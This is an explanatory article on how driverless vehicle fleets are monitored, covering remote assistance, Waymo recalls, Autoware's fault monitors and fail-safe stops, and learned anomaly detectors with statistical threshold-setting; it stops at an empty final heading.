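# How Driverless Vehicle Fleets Are Monitored, What Triggers an Alert, and How Operators Intervene

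## Who watches a car with no driver

A driverless fleet is a group of cars or trucks that a company runs on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Most of the vehicles in service are robotaxis, which passengers hail with a phone. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, had 4,488 of them in November 2026, based on a recall of its whole fleet reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo claims more than half a million trips a week, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

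Besides steering, a human driver notices the sound of a worn bearing, a road worker's wave, or a street that has changed since yesterday. In a driverless car, noticing such things falls to software in the vehicle, staff who may be thousands of miles away, and whoever happens to be nearby. This gets harder as a fleet expands, because new streets present unfamiliar situations. The Star reported in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that by August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities and its cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for.

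### The basic terms

Engineers and regulators take much of their vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the trade as J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries. J3016 defines terms but imposes no requirements.

The *driving task* is everything a driver does in real time to move a vehicle through traffic, including steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, planning the next manoeuvre and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination. A *driving system* is the hardware and software that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis (J3016 calls this an "automated driving system", or ADS). Automatic emergency braking is not a driving system, because it acts only for a moment and the person at the wheel does the rest of the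 driving.

Every robotaxi has an *operating domain*, meaning the types of road, places, speeds, weather and hours of the day it was designed for. Regulators can also set limits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025 that included San Diego and Sacramento among other areas, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with the state's utilities commission. A year later, the company's cars in San Diego could use the city's streets but still not its freeways. Some limits also shift during a trip, when fog comes in or dirt covers the lane lines. Under J3016, the driving system determines when such a change is serious enough to end normal driving.

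The *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when its trip cannot or should not continue. The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the movement that gets it there, which can range from braking in lane to crossing to the shoulder, parking and switching on the hazard lights. The 2021 edition of J3016 has no entry for the manoeuvre. Its nearest term is "fallback", which for a driverless car covers the system's response to a serious failure or to leaving its operating domain. China's new mandatory standards, however, set baselines for "minimum risk maneuvers", according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*.

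J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a person supervises the whole time. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over after an alert. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel is Level 4, which means it drives itself within a limited operating domain and must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a human driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a revised edition of J3016 published in September 2026, describes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

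That wording rules out a need for human *driving* but leaves room for people to help in other ways, a difference a newspaper reader could easily miss. Kim (2026), in *Transportation Research Interdisciplinary Perspectives*, points out that SAE wrote its taxonomy for experts, and that the language isn't adapted for the media and the public, who now use it too.

### Three layers of monitoring

Onboard software is the fastest layer of monitoring, working in milliseconds to seconds. It monitors the road, the vehicle's condition and the driving system's own performance. J3016 gives the example of a faulty brake caliper that pulls a car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. In a Level 2 car the driver feels the pull and corrects it, but in a Level 4 car the driving system has to detect the deviation, steer against it and continue in a restricted "limp-home" mode until it reaches a minimal risk condition.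 In another example, a computing module fails and a backup brings the vehicle to a safe stop. The thresholds for detecting a fault vary by design.

Remote agents, who work in operations centres and can look through a vehicle's cameras, are slower. They need seconds to minutes to open a request, understand the scene and decide. Common standards for this work are only now appearing. In August 2026, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, issued a voluntary guide that covers baseline training topics, ways of assessing agents, interface design and staff well-being (AVSC, 2026). California has gone further and written standards for remote staff into regulation, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

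Fleet-level monitoring takes hours to months. Analysts compare events from many vehicles to find patterns that no single alert reveals, and a design fault shared by every car may show up only in this kind of review. One car driving past a ramp-closure sign may be a fluke, but six such events point to a defect. A recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars passed closure signs and entered planned freeway construction zones. The company's Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings about them on 20 April and restricted freeway driving. J3016 defines monitoring as a real-time activity, so its definition excludes this kind of review.

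The slower layers depend heavily on what the faster ones pass to them. If the onboard software raises no alert, a remote agent may have no reason to look, and the event may come to light only when a passer-by complains or posts a video. Outsiders noticed some of the problems in November 2026, when California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several videos surfaced online. One appeared to show cars entering a construction closure on Highway 101, as TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways* reported.

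### Advice, remote driving and constant watching

Some robotaxi companies employ people who drive the cars remotely, but remote staff far more often do other work.

In *remote assistance*, the vehicle keeps performing the driving task and a person supplies information or advice. J3016 calls this "event-driven" because the person comes in when the driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. In *remote driving*, a person outside the vehicle steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. In continuous remote watching, a person follows a live feed throughout the trip and stands ready to act without a request. J3016 does not list this as a separate role, but it does distinguish watching from being reachable, using the example of a person who hears a telephone ring and need not have been monitoring it. Similarly, a remote assistant need not have been watching the vehicle to respond to its request.

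Remote driving and remote assistance differ in who can overrule whom. Under J3016, a remote driver can overrule the driving system on steering and speed, while a driving system receiving remote assistance can discard the advice. A Waymo agent who proposes a path for the car to follow is still giving assistance because, according to the company's *Fleet response*, the car evaluates the proposal and stays in control. The popular word "teleoperation" blurs this distinction, and J3016 avoids it because writers use it inconsistently.

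*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is the broadest comparison of actual practice. It is based on seven companies' answers to the senator's questions. Its tone is hostile to the industry, but most of its facts are the companies' own statements. According to the report, remote agents generally do not control steering, braking or acceleration. Tesla is an exception. It told the senator that its staff can take control and drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents step in, which would be the most useful single number for judging how much the cars rely on remote help. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a typical car needs help once an hour or once a month.

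Latency, the time a message takes to travel between vehicle and agent, also affects remote driving and remote assistance differently. The senator's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, and it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. A remote driver who sees a delayed image is steering from a position the car has already left. An answer to a question about a closed lane can safely arrive a second late, provided that the car is stopped and the scene has not changed.

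### A lane closure from start to finish

A robotaxi on a city street may meet traffic cones in a lane that its map shows as open. J3016 gives almost the same situation, unannounced road works, as its first example of remote assistance, and Waymo describes a similar case.

The sensors detect the cones, and the software tries to determine which lane they close. Waymo says that its cars resolve "the vast majority" of such situations without help, but gives no figure. This time the cones stand in an odd pattern that could close either lane. The car slows down, and it stops if the software still hasn't determined which lane is closed when the car reaches the cones.

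The car then sends an assistance request. At Waymo, most of these requests are questions, in this case which lane the cones close. The agent who picks it up sees live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D view of what the car's software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The agent may answer the question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, propose a path.

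While it waits, the driving system keeps processing sensor data. A lorry that was blocking the view may pull away before anyone replies, making the advice unnecessary. When the advice arrives, the system checks it against the current scene. The car proceeds if the lane is clear, but it should reject the advice and stay where it is if a worker has just stepped into the lane. It may be able to set off again by itself later. If it can't, Waymo sends a roadside crew to drive it away manually.

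Last, the company logs the question, the answer, the sensor data and what the car did. Reviewers can examine the event alone or alongside hundreds like it. A closure that causes a problem for one car can then be used to test the next version of the software.

This account of the procedure comes from Waymo, which does not report how often its cars reject advice or how often the advice is wrong. The account therefore explains the design but not how well it works.

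### Where the sequence has broken

A failure at the start of the sequence is the hardest to recover from, because a car whose software does not register a closure will not request help. Waymo's freeway recalls are an example. According to the notice about the Phoenix events, the cars could drive at speed in construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The review at the end of the sequence did not fix the problem. Seven months after the committee's first meetings, Waymo filed another recall over cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving, and it was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said nobody had reported a collision or an injury from these events.

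Other failures happened at later steps. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, cars sent more requests for help than remote agents could promptly answer. In the Austin school-bus case, a remote agent gave wrong information and the car's own check did not stop it from illegally passing the bus, according to the federal investigation cited in the senator's report. Tesla's crashes under remote driving happened while a person was controlling the car directly, rather than giving it advice it could refuse.

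Several failures involved the choice between moving and staying stopped. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. In Wuhan, many robotaxis stopped in traffic at about the same time. After a shooting in Austin, a stopped robotaxi got in the way of an ambulance. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily out of view.

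Alerts can also be false alarms. *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (The Star, 2026) describes Los Angeles firefighters opening the door of a robotaxi to find a man who had dozed off on his way home from a party.

### Why cars stop, and when a stopped car is a hazard

Stopping is the usual safe response because it removes a lot of danger and requires little knowledge. A car with a sensor that may be faulty can do far less harm at rest than in motion. Even slowing down helps, because a vehicle's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so dropping from 40 to 20 miles per hour removes three quarters of it. Stopping also gives the slower layers time to respond, and it requires very little working equipment. J3016 describes a last resort, the "failure mitigation strategy", for rare catastrophes that disable the driving system, such as the loss of both main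 and backup power. The vehicle then brakes to a halt wherever it is.

A driverless car that stops wherever it happens to be may stop somewhere dangerous. On a freeway, the traffic behind it may be closing at 65 miles per hour. On a narrow street, it can hold up a fire engine. The danger now comes from what happens around the car rather than from what the car might do, and exposure grows with every minute it stands there. A remote agent's slow answer can therefore matter even when the car is not moving.

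On 16 November 2026, a Waymo car in San Diego got stuck on active rail tracks and reversed through the crossing barrier to avoid a train, according to TechRadar. The local transit agency opened an investigation, and Waymo did not respond to KPBS's questions about the event. If the published account is right, staying on the tracks would have been the worst option and breaking through the barrier was a reasonable way out. The account does not explain how the car got stuck.

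Under J3016, the right minimal risk condition depends on the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, and choosing it may involve weighing the risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. The standard gives no method for weighing these risks, so developers have to write their own.

The same trade-off underlies a dispute over what remote agents are for. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars typically pull over if they lose timely contact with an agent. His office reads this as a concession that the cars rely on people to get through dangerous situations. The companies answer that the driving system can perform every driving task safely without remote help. This fits J3016, in which the stated purpose of remote assistance is to let the trip continue. Their answer holds as long as the car can find a harmless place to stop. But if it stops on a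 railway crossing or in front of an ambulance, safety depends on continuing the trip, and a car that can't do that alone needs an agent's help quickly.

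## On-board fault monitoring in an open-source driving system

A driverless car can respond to a fault only if its software detects it. Commercial robotaxi companies keep that software private, so outsiders mostly rely on the companies' own descriptions. Autoware, by contrast, is a complete driving system whose code and documentation anyone can read, and companies and universities adapt it to their own vehicles. Version 2.0 came out on 2 November 2026, according to the Autoware Foundation's *News*.

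Autoware's new version offers a planner that learned to drive from data, but the older rule-based software is still the default, according to *Architecture 2.0*. Some of the settings quoted here come from 2024 and 2025 documentation, and later releases may have changed them. They are also only defaults, and a company that put Autoware on public roads would normally choose its own values for its vehicle.

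### Missing messages and failing computers

Autoware consists of many programs that send one another messages. One estimates the car's position, another detects objects, and another plans a path. When a program crashes or a sensor loses power, the first symptom is often that its messages stop.

The simplest defence is a heartbeat, a message sent at regular intervals to show that a connection still works. Autoware's *System monitoring* describes its heartbeat as a way to check communication with the driving system. Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate* lists a setting that makes the command gate, the last program before the vehicle's own controls, check the emergency-stop heartbeat. Without a heartbeat, a broken emergency-stop link would look the same as a working link on which nobody had ordered a stop.

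Autoware's *topic_state_monitor* reports an error when an ordinary message has never arrived, has stopped arriving or arrives far too rarely, and a warning when it has only slowed down. In the 2024 documentation, the monitor is set to check ten times a second and to report a timeout after 1.0 second without a message. It gives the warning when the message rate falls below 0.5 and the low-rate error when it falls below 0.1.

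If those rates are in messages per second, they add little to the timeout, because messages that arrive less than once every two seconds already exceed a one-second limit. To catch a laser scanner that drops from ten scans a second to five, an engineer has to set a much higher rate for that scanner.

In an older design note, TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops Autoware, defines the timing requirement formally. Each processing path *i* has a deadline *d<sub>i</sub>*, and its *j*-th run takes time *l<sub>i,j</sub>*. The system must detect every case in which *l<sub>i,j</sub>* > *d<sub>i</sub>* and be able to act on it. The deadline doesn't change with the car's speed, so engineers are supposed to pick a value strict enough for the whole operating domain. A fixed deadline is simple and predictable, but it can cause unnecessary stops at low speed, or late stops at high speed if engineers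 set it too long.

Computers can also deteriorate before any message goes missing. Autoware's *System launch files* shows that version 2.0 always starts programs that check processing times, delays along the processing chain and accidental duplicates of the same program. A separate system monitor is on by default. Its disk warnings, listed in Autoware's *ROS parameters*, include one for a single recovered error and one for writing more than 103.5 megabytes a second. Neither condition is dangerous in itself, but a disk that is wearing out or overloaded can slow down other programs or lose the recordings that engineers need after an incident.

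Position is harder to check because a car on the road has no perfect record of where it is. Autoware estimates its position by matching laser scans against a stored map and combining the result with motion measurements. Its position error monitor relies on an estimate of the error. If the scans match the wrong stretch of a repetitive wall or tunnel, the estimated error may be small even though the real error is large.

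### Checks on the path and the controls

A planner can send its messages on time and still produce an impossible path. Autoware 2.0 therefore passes every path through a validator before the control software follows it, whichever planner produced it. Autoware's *Trajectory Checker* lists the kinds of path the validator rejects, such as one that starts too far from the car or is too short for the car to stop at a given deceleration. A second validator compares the control software's output with the path it should be following.

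The defaults below come from Autoware's *Planning Validator*, in a copy kept by an outside developer, and from Autoware's *Control Validator*.

| What the software checks | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Planned acceleration or braking | 9.8 m/s² |
| Planned steering angle | 1.414 radians (81 degrees) |
| Planned steering rate | 10 radians per second |
| Gap between planned and actual speed | 100 m/s |
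| Gap between the predicted path and the reference path | 1.0 m |
| Distance driven past a stopping point | 0.8 m |
| Speed threshold for rolling backwards | 0.5 m/s |

The limits on the planned path are very loose. The acceleration limit of 9.8 m/s² is that of a falling object, and the speed gap limit of 100 m/s is 360 km/h, which a road vehicle would never reach. These defaults can catch corrupted numbers and gross software errors, but they can't distinguish a good path from a bad one. The control limits are much tighter. A metre of sideways error on a city street could put the car in the next lane.

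In April 2025, the planning validator also lacked a check on time to collision, meaning the seconds left before the car would hit something on its planned path. Autoware's documentation listed this as a feature to be added. Other programs cover part of this gap. Autoware's programs for checking the control output include automatic emergency braking, a lane-departure checker and a collision detector. The command gate then limits abnormal values, such as a sudden change of steering, before sending commands to the vehicle.

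The design of version 2.0 includes a stricter check, a "selector" that will compare paths from several planners, remove those that are unsafe or break traffic rules, and rank the rest. Its code exists, but version 2.0.0 does not start it. If an engineer switches on the learned planner today, the system uses that planner's first suggestion, with some automatic adjustments, and checks it with the ordinary validator.

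### From a failed part to a vehicle state

The car must decide from dozens of warnings and errors whether it can carry on. Autoware does this with a diagnostic graph, a chart of which functions depend on which parts. It works much like a fault tree, the diagram safety engineers use to trace how a small failure can cause a large one. According to Autoware's *diagnostic_graph_aggregator*, each operating mode has its own tree, and several trees can share a branch.

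Autoware's *Diagnostics* gives a small example in which a camera reports an error. Perception depends on the camera, so it is also in error, and autonomous mode, which depends on perception, becomes unavailable. Emergency mode remains available because it depends only on the connection to the vehicle.

Engineers define these connections for each vehicle, and a mistake can make a working sensor check useless. For example, if nobody connects the rear camera to autonomous mode, the car will keep driving even after the monitor reports that the camera has failed.

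An intermittent fault, such as a loose cable, may produce an error, clear, and return a few seconds later. Autoware can "latch" an error that lasts beyond a set time, which keeps it active until something resets it. With the latch time at 1.0 second, a half-second error clears by itself, but a 1.5-second error stays active even after the cable recovers. A short latch time helps keep a car that may have a fault off the road, but it also strands more vehicles.

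### Choosing how to stop

When autonomous mode becomes unavailable, a component called the MRM handler picks a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). Autoware's *Fail-safe* defines three. In an emergency stop, the car brakes immediately and as hard as it can. In a comfortable stop, it still stops quickly but brakes more gently. In a pull-over, it moves to the side of the road before stopping.

The handler selects from the manoeuvres that the diagnostics still report as available. By default, it can switch from a comfortable stop or a pull-over to an emergency stop, but not back. This rule makes sense when the car's condition is getting worse, because a gentle stop relies on more equipment for longer, and if some of that equipment fails on the way, braking hard may be the only option left.

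Autoware's standard launch configuration turns off the pull-over, so a car running it stops in its lane, gently or hard. This avoids a pull-over with damaged equipment, which is difficult because the car must detect traffic beside it, find a free space and steer into it. The Cruise collision showed how badly a pull-over can go wrong, but a car that stops in its lane is left standing in traffic.

The international standard ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) sets out a way to classify these manoeuvres and basic principles for deciding between them. The first part covers the simplest cases, stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane.

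Other software can also request a stop. An application sends the request under its own name, and Autoware chooses the manoeuvre. The request creates an artificial error in the diagnostics, which makes the normal modes unavailable and starts the same process as a real fault. The error remains until the same application cancels it. A company could use this to let its operations centre stop a car without giving a remote agent control of the brakes.

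When the manoeuvre ends, Autoware reports whether it succeeded or failed. Success officially means that the vehicle is in a safe condition. Yet the inputs listed in Autoware's *mrm_handler* cover the car's motion, its operating mode and the status of each manoeuvre. None describes the traffic or where the car has stopped, so it appears that a car stopped on a railway crossing could report success.

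### A sensor fails at 50 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when its laser scanner stops sending data. The message monitor has a default timeout of 1.0 second and may need another 0.1 seconds to register it, because it checks ten times a second. In Autoware's November 2025 documentation, the MRM handler also runs ten times a second, which can add up to another 0.1 seconds, and it allows 0.01 seconds for the chosen manoeuvre to respond.

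The total distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the time before braking and *a* the deceleration. This example assumes decelerations of 6 m/s² for a hard stop on a dry road and 2 m/s² for a gentle one, which are not Autoware settings.

| Stage | Hard stop | Gentle stop |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the missing message | 1.10 s, 15.3 m | 1.10 s, 15.3 m |
| Choosing and starting a manoeuvre | 0.11 s, 1.5 m | 0.11 s, 1.5 m |
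| Braking | 2.3 s, 16.1 m | 6.9 s, 48.2 m |
| Total | 3.5 s, 32.9 m | 8.2 s, 65.0 m |

The real distances would be slightly longer, since the diagnostic graph takes time to update and the brakes take time to build up pressure. In a hard stop, the car covers about half of its stopping distance before the brakes come on, and nearly all of that delay is the timeout. Cutting the timeout to 0.2 seconds would save 11 metres, but any short delay in a busy computer could then trigger an emergency stop, and a car that brakes hard for no visible reason may cause a collision behind it.

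At 100 km/h the distance before braking doubles and the braking distance quadruples, so the hard stop takes about 98 metres and the gentle one about 227. A timeout that is acceptable in a city may be far too long on a freeway, so the fixed deadlines TIER IV describes have to suit the fastest road in the operating domain.

The gentle stop looks safer for passengers and for the car behind, but the car travels another 32 metres without a working laser scanner. That may be fine if cameras and radar still cover the road ahead. If the scanner was the car's main way of detecting obstacles, the hard stop is the better choice despite the risk of being hit from behind.

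### Why the monitor needs to be independent

If the path planner crashes or freezes, any health check inside it stops too, so something outside the planner has to detect that its messages have stopped. The monitor can fail in the same way, so Autoware's MRM handler checks for regular reports on which modes are available. If none arrives for 0.5 seconds, the handler triggers an emergency stop without first diagnosing the cause.

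A monitor can be more or less independent of the system it checks. If it runs as a separate program, it keeps working when the planner crashes, but not when the computer running both fails. Moving it to a second computer doesn't help if the two computers share a power supply and that supply fails. Even separate computers can fail together if they run the same faulty code, or miss the same obstacle because they use the same camera.

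Autoware's developers have been reconsidering which programs should check for late messages. In March 2026, *refactor(component_state_monitor): replace topic state monitor by control_exe_node timeout* (takam5f2, 2026) proposed removing the outside monitor for the planned path, because the control program that receives the path already checks for late messages. A similar proposal by takam5f2 covered messages to one of the planning programs. The receiver can detect whether a message reached it, while an outside monitor can detect only whether the message reached the monitor. However, the receiver's check stops if the receiver crashes, so removing the outside monitor is safe only if another program detects that crash.

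According to Autoware's *mrm_emergency_stop_operator*, the first command of an emergency stop starts from the last output of the control software. This avoids a sudden jump in steering or braking, but that output may come from the software that caused the problem. A newer command gate, which Autoware documents but leaves off by default, can generate a stop command itself.

Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, separates detection from action more clearly. In the design introduced with version 3.0 in 2018, a monitor module checks the hardware and the other software, and a guardian module sits between the control software and the vehicle's internal network. Guardian normally passes commands through unchanged. When monitor reports a failure, guardian blocks the commands and stops the car. It brakes slowly if the ultrasonic sensors are working and detect no obstacle,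 and hard if they do not respond. Apollo thus set how hard to brake by checking the surroundings with simple, separate sensors, whereas Autoware's handler relies on reports about its own components.

Good detection is not enough if the brakes or steering fail. Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, addresses such failures in its safety case, the structured argument a company uses to justify removing the driver. One of its main claims, "fail-safe", is that the truck remains acceptably safe when faults and failures occur. This covers more than Autoware can, because Autoware is software and the vehicle's builder has to supply the backup brakes, steering and power. But Aurora's claim only describes a result, and Aurora has an interest in it being true. Autoware makes no such promise about any particular vehicle, but outsiders can read its thresholds and check the reasoning.

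### Testing a monitor by breaking things

Serious faults are rare in normal driving, so engineers create them on purpose, a practice called fault injection. RoboticLab's *Validation of Control & Planning*, a teaching text, describes how to do this with Autoware in a simulator.

In a simulator, the tester first weakens or cuts off the car's satellite positioning and motion sensors. The simulator provides the car's true position, which isn't available on a real road, so the tester can compare it with Autoware's estimate in every frame and measure how far the estimate drifts. Testers can use the results to set a limit, such as the largest average error allowed before the car must slow down or avoid certain manoeuvres.

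A second set-up places simulated vehicle computers and data connections between Autoware and the simulated car. The tester can then, for example, disable the steering module or interfere with the counters and checksums that reveal lost and corrupted messages. A simulator of roads and traffic would normally leave out these computers and connections.

RoboticLab explains a method but does not report how well Autoware's monitors performed. Judging them would require knowing what share of the injected faults they detected, how quickly they did so, and how often they stopped a healthy car. The default settings do not provide this information. In November 2025, the documentation for the MRM handler, which makes the final choice of manoeuvre, still listed "TBD" under "Assumptions / Known limits".

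Simulation also mainly covers faults that engineers have thought of. A tester can cut a sensor's power more easily than reproduce a connector fault that appears only on cold mornings. Tests on a single simulated car will also miss faults that affect many vehicles at once, as in the Wuhan stoppage, where each car's decision to stop could be reasonable by itself but the stopped cars together blocked traffic.

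### Healthy components that are wrong

All of these monitors look for signs of malfunction, such as late messages, impossible values, overloaded computers or a car that strays from its path, but a component can be wrong without showing any of these signs.

If the object detector misclassifies a person in a dark costume as a shadow, it still sends its list of objects on time and in the correct format, but without the person. The planner then produces a smooth path through where the person is standing, and the path passes the validator because its acceleration, steering and length are all normal. The control software follows the path to within a few centimetres, and every entry in the diagnostic graph is "OK".

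Emergency braking may still prevent the collision if it uses a different sensor or detection method. If it relies on the same list of objects, it will repeat the error. A check on the control output will also miss the error, because the car is following the planner's output exactly.

The Waymo cars that failed to recognise freeway construction zones had no broken part for a health monitor to detect, so shorter timeouts and tighter limits would not have helped. The cars would have needed a way to detect that the scene was unfamiliar, which is what learned anomaly detectors are for.

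## Learned detectors of unfamiliar scenes

A learned anomaly detector scores how unusual a scene or a planned movement is, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Engineers train the detector on recorded driving, or start from a general model already trained on images and text from the internet, instead of writing a rule for each hazard. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data "out of distribution". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends also monitoring the flow of data and the model's running time, so learned detectors add to health checks rather than replace them.

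Some of the hardest scenes contain only familiar objects, but in the wrong place. Researchers call these scenes "semantic anomalies". *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) gives two real examples: a car that braked for a stop sign on a billboard, and a Tesla that detected traffic lights carried on a truck as active signals.

### What a detector can measure

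One approach measures the driving software's uncertainty. Engineers can train several copies of a model and compare their answers. If five copies give an object five different labels, the scene probably differs from their training data. *DRARL* (2025), a paper on improving driving software after failures, notes that high uncertainty indicates a high chance of failure. However, copies trained on the same data can agree on the same mistake. They may also be certain, and correct, that a billboard shows a stop sign, in which case this method would not flag the scene.

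Another approach measures how far a new scene is from scenes recorded on drives that went well. A neural network turns an image or a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar content. The detector stores embeddings from the good drives and compares the new scene's embedding with them. It needs no examples of hazards, which is useful because hazards are rare. But harmless scenes can also be far from the stored examples if they are unfamiliar. Ronecker and colleagues got false alarms from patches of vegetation and unusual buildings.

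A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can assess the scene directly. It has general knowledge that a driving system may lack, such as the fact that traffic lights on the back of a truck don't control traffic. But it can be slow to answer, and its answers depend on how engineers word the question.

A detector can also learn from past failures. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) trained a network on moments when a driving model's speed or steering differed too much from a human driver's. The network predicted failures two seconds ahead, so that a person could take over. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) describes later studies by Kuhn and colleagues that predicted disengagements, when automated driving ends and a person takes over. One study used the car's motion and the number of objects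 around it, and another used the car's planned paths.

Records of past interventions are inconsistent training data. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) pointed out that no accepted standard determined when a disengagement should occur, and that manufacturers did not publish their own definitions. For 2018, Waymo claimed one disengagement per 11,000 miles and Nuro one per 1,000, a gap that may partly reflect different rules. Driverless cars also have no driver on board to supply these records. If one enters a closed lane without requesting help, the event becomes a training example only if somebody notices it.

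### A fast detector and a slow model

By 2024, large language models could explain why a scene was odd, but too slowly for use in a moving vehicle. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system from Stanford University and the chip maker NVIDIA that divides the work between a fast detector and a slower language model.

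In the version that flew on a drone, an object detector lists what the camera shows, and a small language model turns the list into an embedding. The simplest score is

*s* = −max<sub>*i*</sub> (*e<sub>i</sub>* · *e*) / (‖*e<sub>i</sub>*‖ ‖*e*‖)

where *e* is the embedding of the new scene and *e<sub>i</sub>* is one of the stored embeddings. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The minus sign gives unfamiliar scenes higher scores. For example, a scene whose closest match has a similarity of 0.95 scores −0.95, and one whose closest match reaches only 0.60 scores −0.60. With a threshold of −0.80, only the second scene raises an alert. In most of its tests the team used the five closest matches instead of one.

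An alert starts the slow model, a larger language model that receives a description of the scene and a list of possible fallbacks. It outputs either that the vehicle can continue or which fallback to use. In one drone test, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, and the slow model correctly output that the landing could continue.

The slow model's answer is useless if it arrives too late for the vehicle to act on it, so the planner prepares before any alert. It repeatedly computes a normal path and several fallback paths, each ending in a safe region within *T* time steps. A car's fallback paths might end on the shoulder or with a stop in the lane. All the fallback paths must be identical for the first *K* time steps, the longest the slow model may take to answer.

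After an alert, the vehicle follows this shared stretch. It generally slows down, which keeps more options open. It doesn't have to choose a fallback until the answer arrives, and then it either returns to normal operation or commits to the chosen fallback.

Sinha and colleagues proved that if the planner has a feasible fallback at the start, it will always have at least one, and that the vehicle will reach the fallback the slow model chooses. The proof assumes that the model of the vehicle's motion is accurate and that the slow model answers within *K* steps. It does not cover hazards that the fast detector misses or poor choices by the slow model.

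In 500 simulated drone scenarios, AESOP, which plans for the slow model's delay, reached the chosen safe region every time. A planner that kept fallbacks ready but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that planned a fallback only after the model's answer arrived succeeded in 15%.

The simulation allowed the slow model 1.5 seconds to respond. On the real drone, the fast detector took about 0.05 seconds, but GPT-3.5, queried over a network, took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. A car moving at a steady 50 km/h would travel 43 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 and 262 metres while waiting for GPT-4. The slow model also made mistakes. In a test with written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

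On driving scenes, the team tested only the detector, using images from the CARLA simulator. Its best version detected 95% of anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate, but the simulator gave it a perfect list of objects. A version that worked directly from the images, using a model called CLIP, detected 86% with the same false-alarm rate. SCOD, a method based on the object detector's uncertainty, detected 40% with a 6% false-alarm rate.

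*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a later system, FORTRESS, that does more of the slow reasoning in advance. FORTRESS identifies fallback goals and likely failures during normal operation. When a monitor raises an alert, FORTRESS only has to plan a path to one of those goals that avoids unsafe areas.

### Setting the threshold

Sinha and colleagues set their threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from normal operation, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. They suggested conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a guarantee, as a future improvement.

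In the method's standard form, engineers collect *n* calibration scores from normal driving and choose an acceptable false-alarm rate *a*. The threshold is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 9,999 scores and a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the 9,990th smallest score.

If a new scene is normal and comes from the same conditions as the calibration scenes, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 10,000 positions when ranked among their scores. Ten of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.

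A rate this low needs at least 999 calibration scores, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest of them. The guarantee holds only on average across the calibration sets engineers might have collected. About 1 in 20 sets of 999 scores would give a real false-alarm rate above 0.3%.

The guarantee fails when conditions change, because snow, a new type of camera or a new city can raise the scores of normal scenes. When Sinha and colleagues tested the CLIP detector on routes missing from its stored examples, its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% because slight visual differences were enough to trigger it. A robotaxi company that expands to a new city would face the same problem in every car it sends there.

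The guarantee also fails when frames are correlated. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 9,999 frames in less than 17 minutes, but those frames might cover only a few streets in one kind of weather, so they contain far less information than frames from 9,999 separate situations.

Near-identical frames can also push the threshold too low. If the detector compares each calibration frame with all the others, the closest match is usually the frame just before or after it. Every calibration scene then looks very familiar, so the score for an ordinary new street exceeds the threshold. Ronecker and colleagues avoided this by comparing each frame only with frames from other recordings. Using one score per drive would make the scores more independent, but a 0.1% rate would then require at least 999 drives.

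### Tests from 2025 and 2026

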